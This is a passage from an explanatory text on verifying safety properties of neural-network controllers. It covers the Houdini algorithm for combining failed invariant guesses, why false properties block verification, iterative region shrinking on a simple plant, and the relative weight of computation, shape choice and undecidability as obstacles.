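Parts of failed guesses can still form an invariant together. Kamath and colleagues collect the parts of all failed candidates and apply the Houdini algorithm, which repeatedly removes any part that fails. Suppose the guesses for the two-unit network are a ≤ 0.9, a ≤ 1, b ≤ 0.2 and b ≤ 1. The starting state (1, 0) rules out a ≤ 0.9. The check then rules out b ≤ 0.2, because a = 1 leads to b = 0.5. The remaining bounds, a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1, are inductive together. Four guesses could form 15 combinations, but Houdini needs at most one round of checks per guess.

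NP-completeness describes only the worst case, and many checks are quick in practice. An induction check has to cover only one step, whereas unrolling covers every step up to the horizon. For the small networks tested by Jacoby and colleagues, a typical query took only seconds. Larger systems still require a lot of computation, such as the billions of boxes needed to certify the drone with eight state variables.

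### When there is no invariant

Every true safety property has an invariant, so a property without one is false. Many properties in the experiments described earlier were false, including most of those that Khmelnitsky and colleagues checked on LSTMs and all four angle limits for the 16-unit Cart Pole controller. The verifier refuted each of those limits in less than 3 seconds.

Such failures happen because training improves a network's results on the states it visits, while consecution must hold at every state in the set. A region can look safe over millions of simulated steps and still contain a state at its edge from which the next step leaves the region.

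Sometimes removing such states is enough. For the clipped controller on the plant x′ = 1.2x + u + w, suppose the verifier starts with the region |x| ≤ 5. States with |x| above 4.92 can leave this region in one step, so the verifier removes them. States with |x| above 4.85 can then leave the smaller region, so it removes those too. The bound on |x| keeps falling but never drops below 4.5, so the starting states |x| ≤ 4 are never removed and the property is true.

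With the weaker controller u = −0.21x, the cuts remove the starting state x = 4 after 19 rounds, and after 69 rounds no states are left. No nonempty subset of the original region is inductive, so a better search or a richer template would not find one.

A developer can respond by training the network to stay inside a chosen region. Like joint training of controllers and certificates, this often works, but it changes the network being verified, so it doesn't help an inspector or a company that cannot retrain the controller.

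### What stops verifiers in practice

False properties are the most serious obstacle in the experiments, because no improvement in the search can find an invariant that proves a false property. The experiments suggest that looking for a violation first is worthwhile, particularly because the Cart Pole failures took seconds to find. Researchers chose the networks and properties, so the experiments do not show how common false properties are for deployed networks.

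For true properties, the next biggest obstacle is the amount of computation needed, ahead of the choice of shape. A verifier can often use more computation to get a shape that fits better. Star sets, for example, keep more detail than the linear template of Jacoby and colleagues and proved true properties that the template could not. But precise methods soon become slow, as the timeouts on the 32-unit Cart Pole controller illustrate. If checks took less computation, verifiers could use shapes that fit better. This would not help in a case like the exact rotation, where no number of flat faces is enough.

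Missing intent ranks lower because the evidence for it is indirect. Language models found most program invariants even when the programs lacked informative names, and no experiment here separates the effect of missing intent from that of size.

Undecidability is the least important obstacle for the networks tested so far. Verification failed because the verifiers found violations, ran out of time or computed bounds that were too loose, and none of these failures came from a network that simulated a Turing machine. For networks with exact arithmetic, undecidability still rules out a general solution, however fast computers become.
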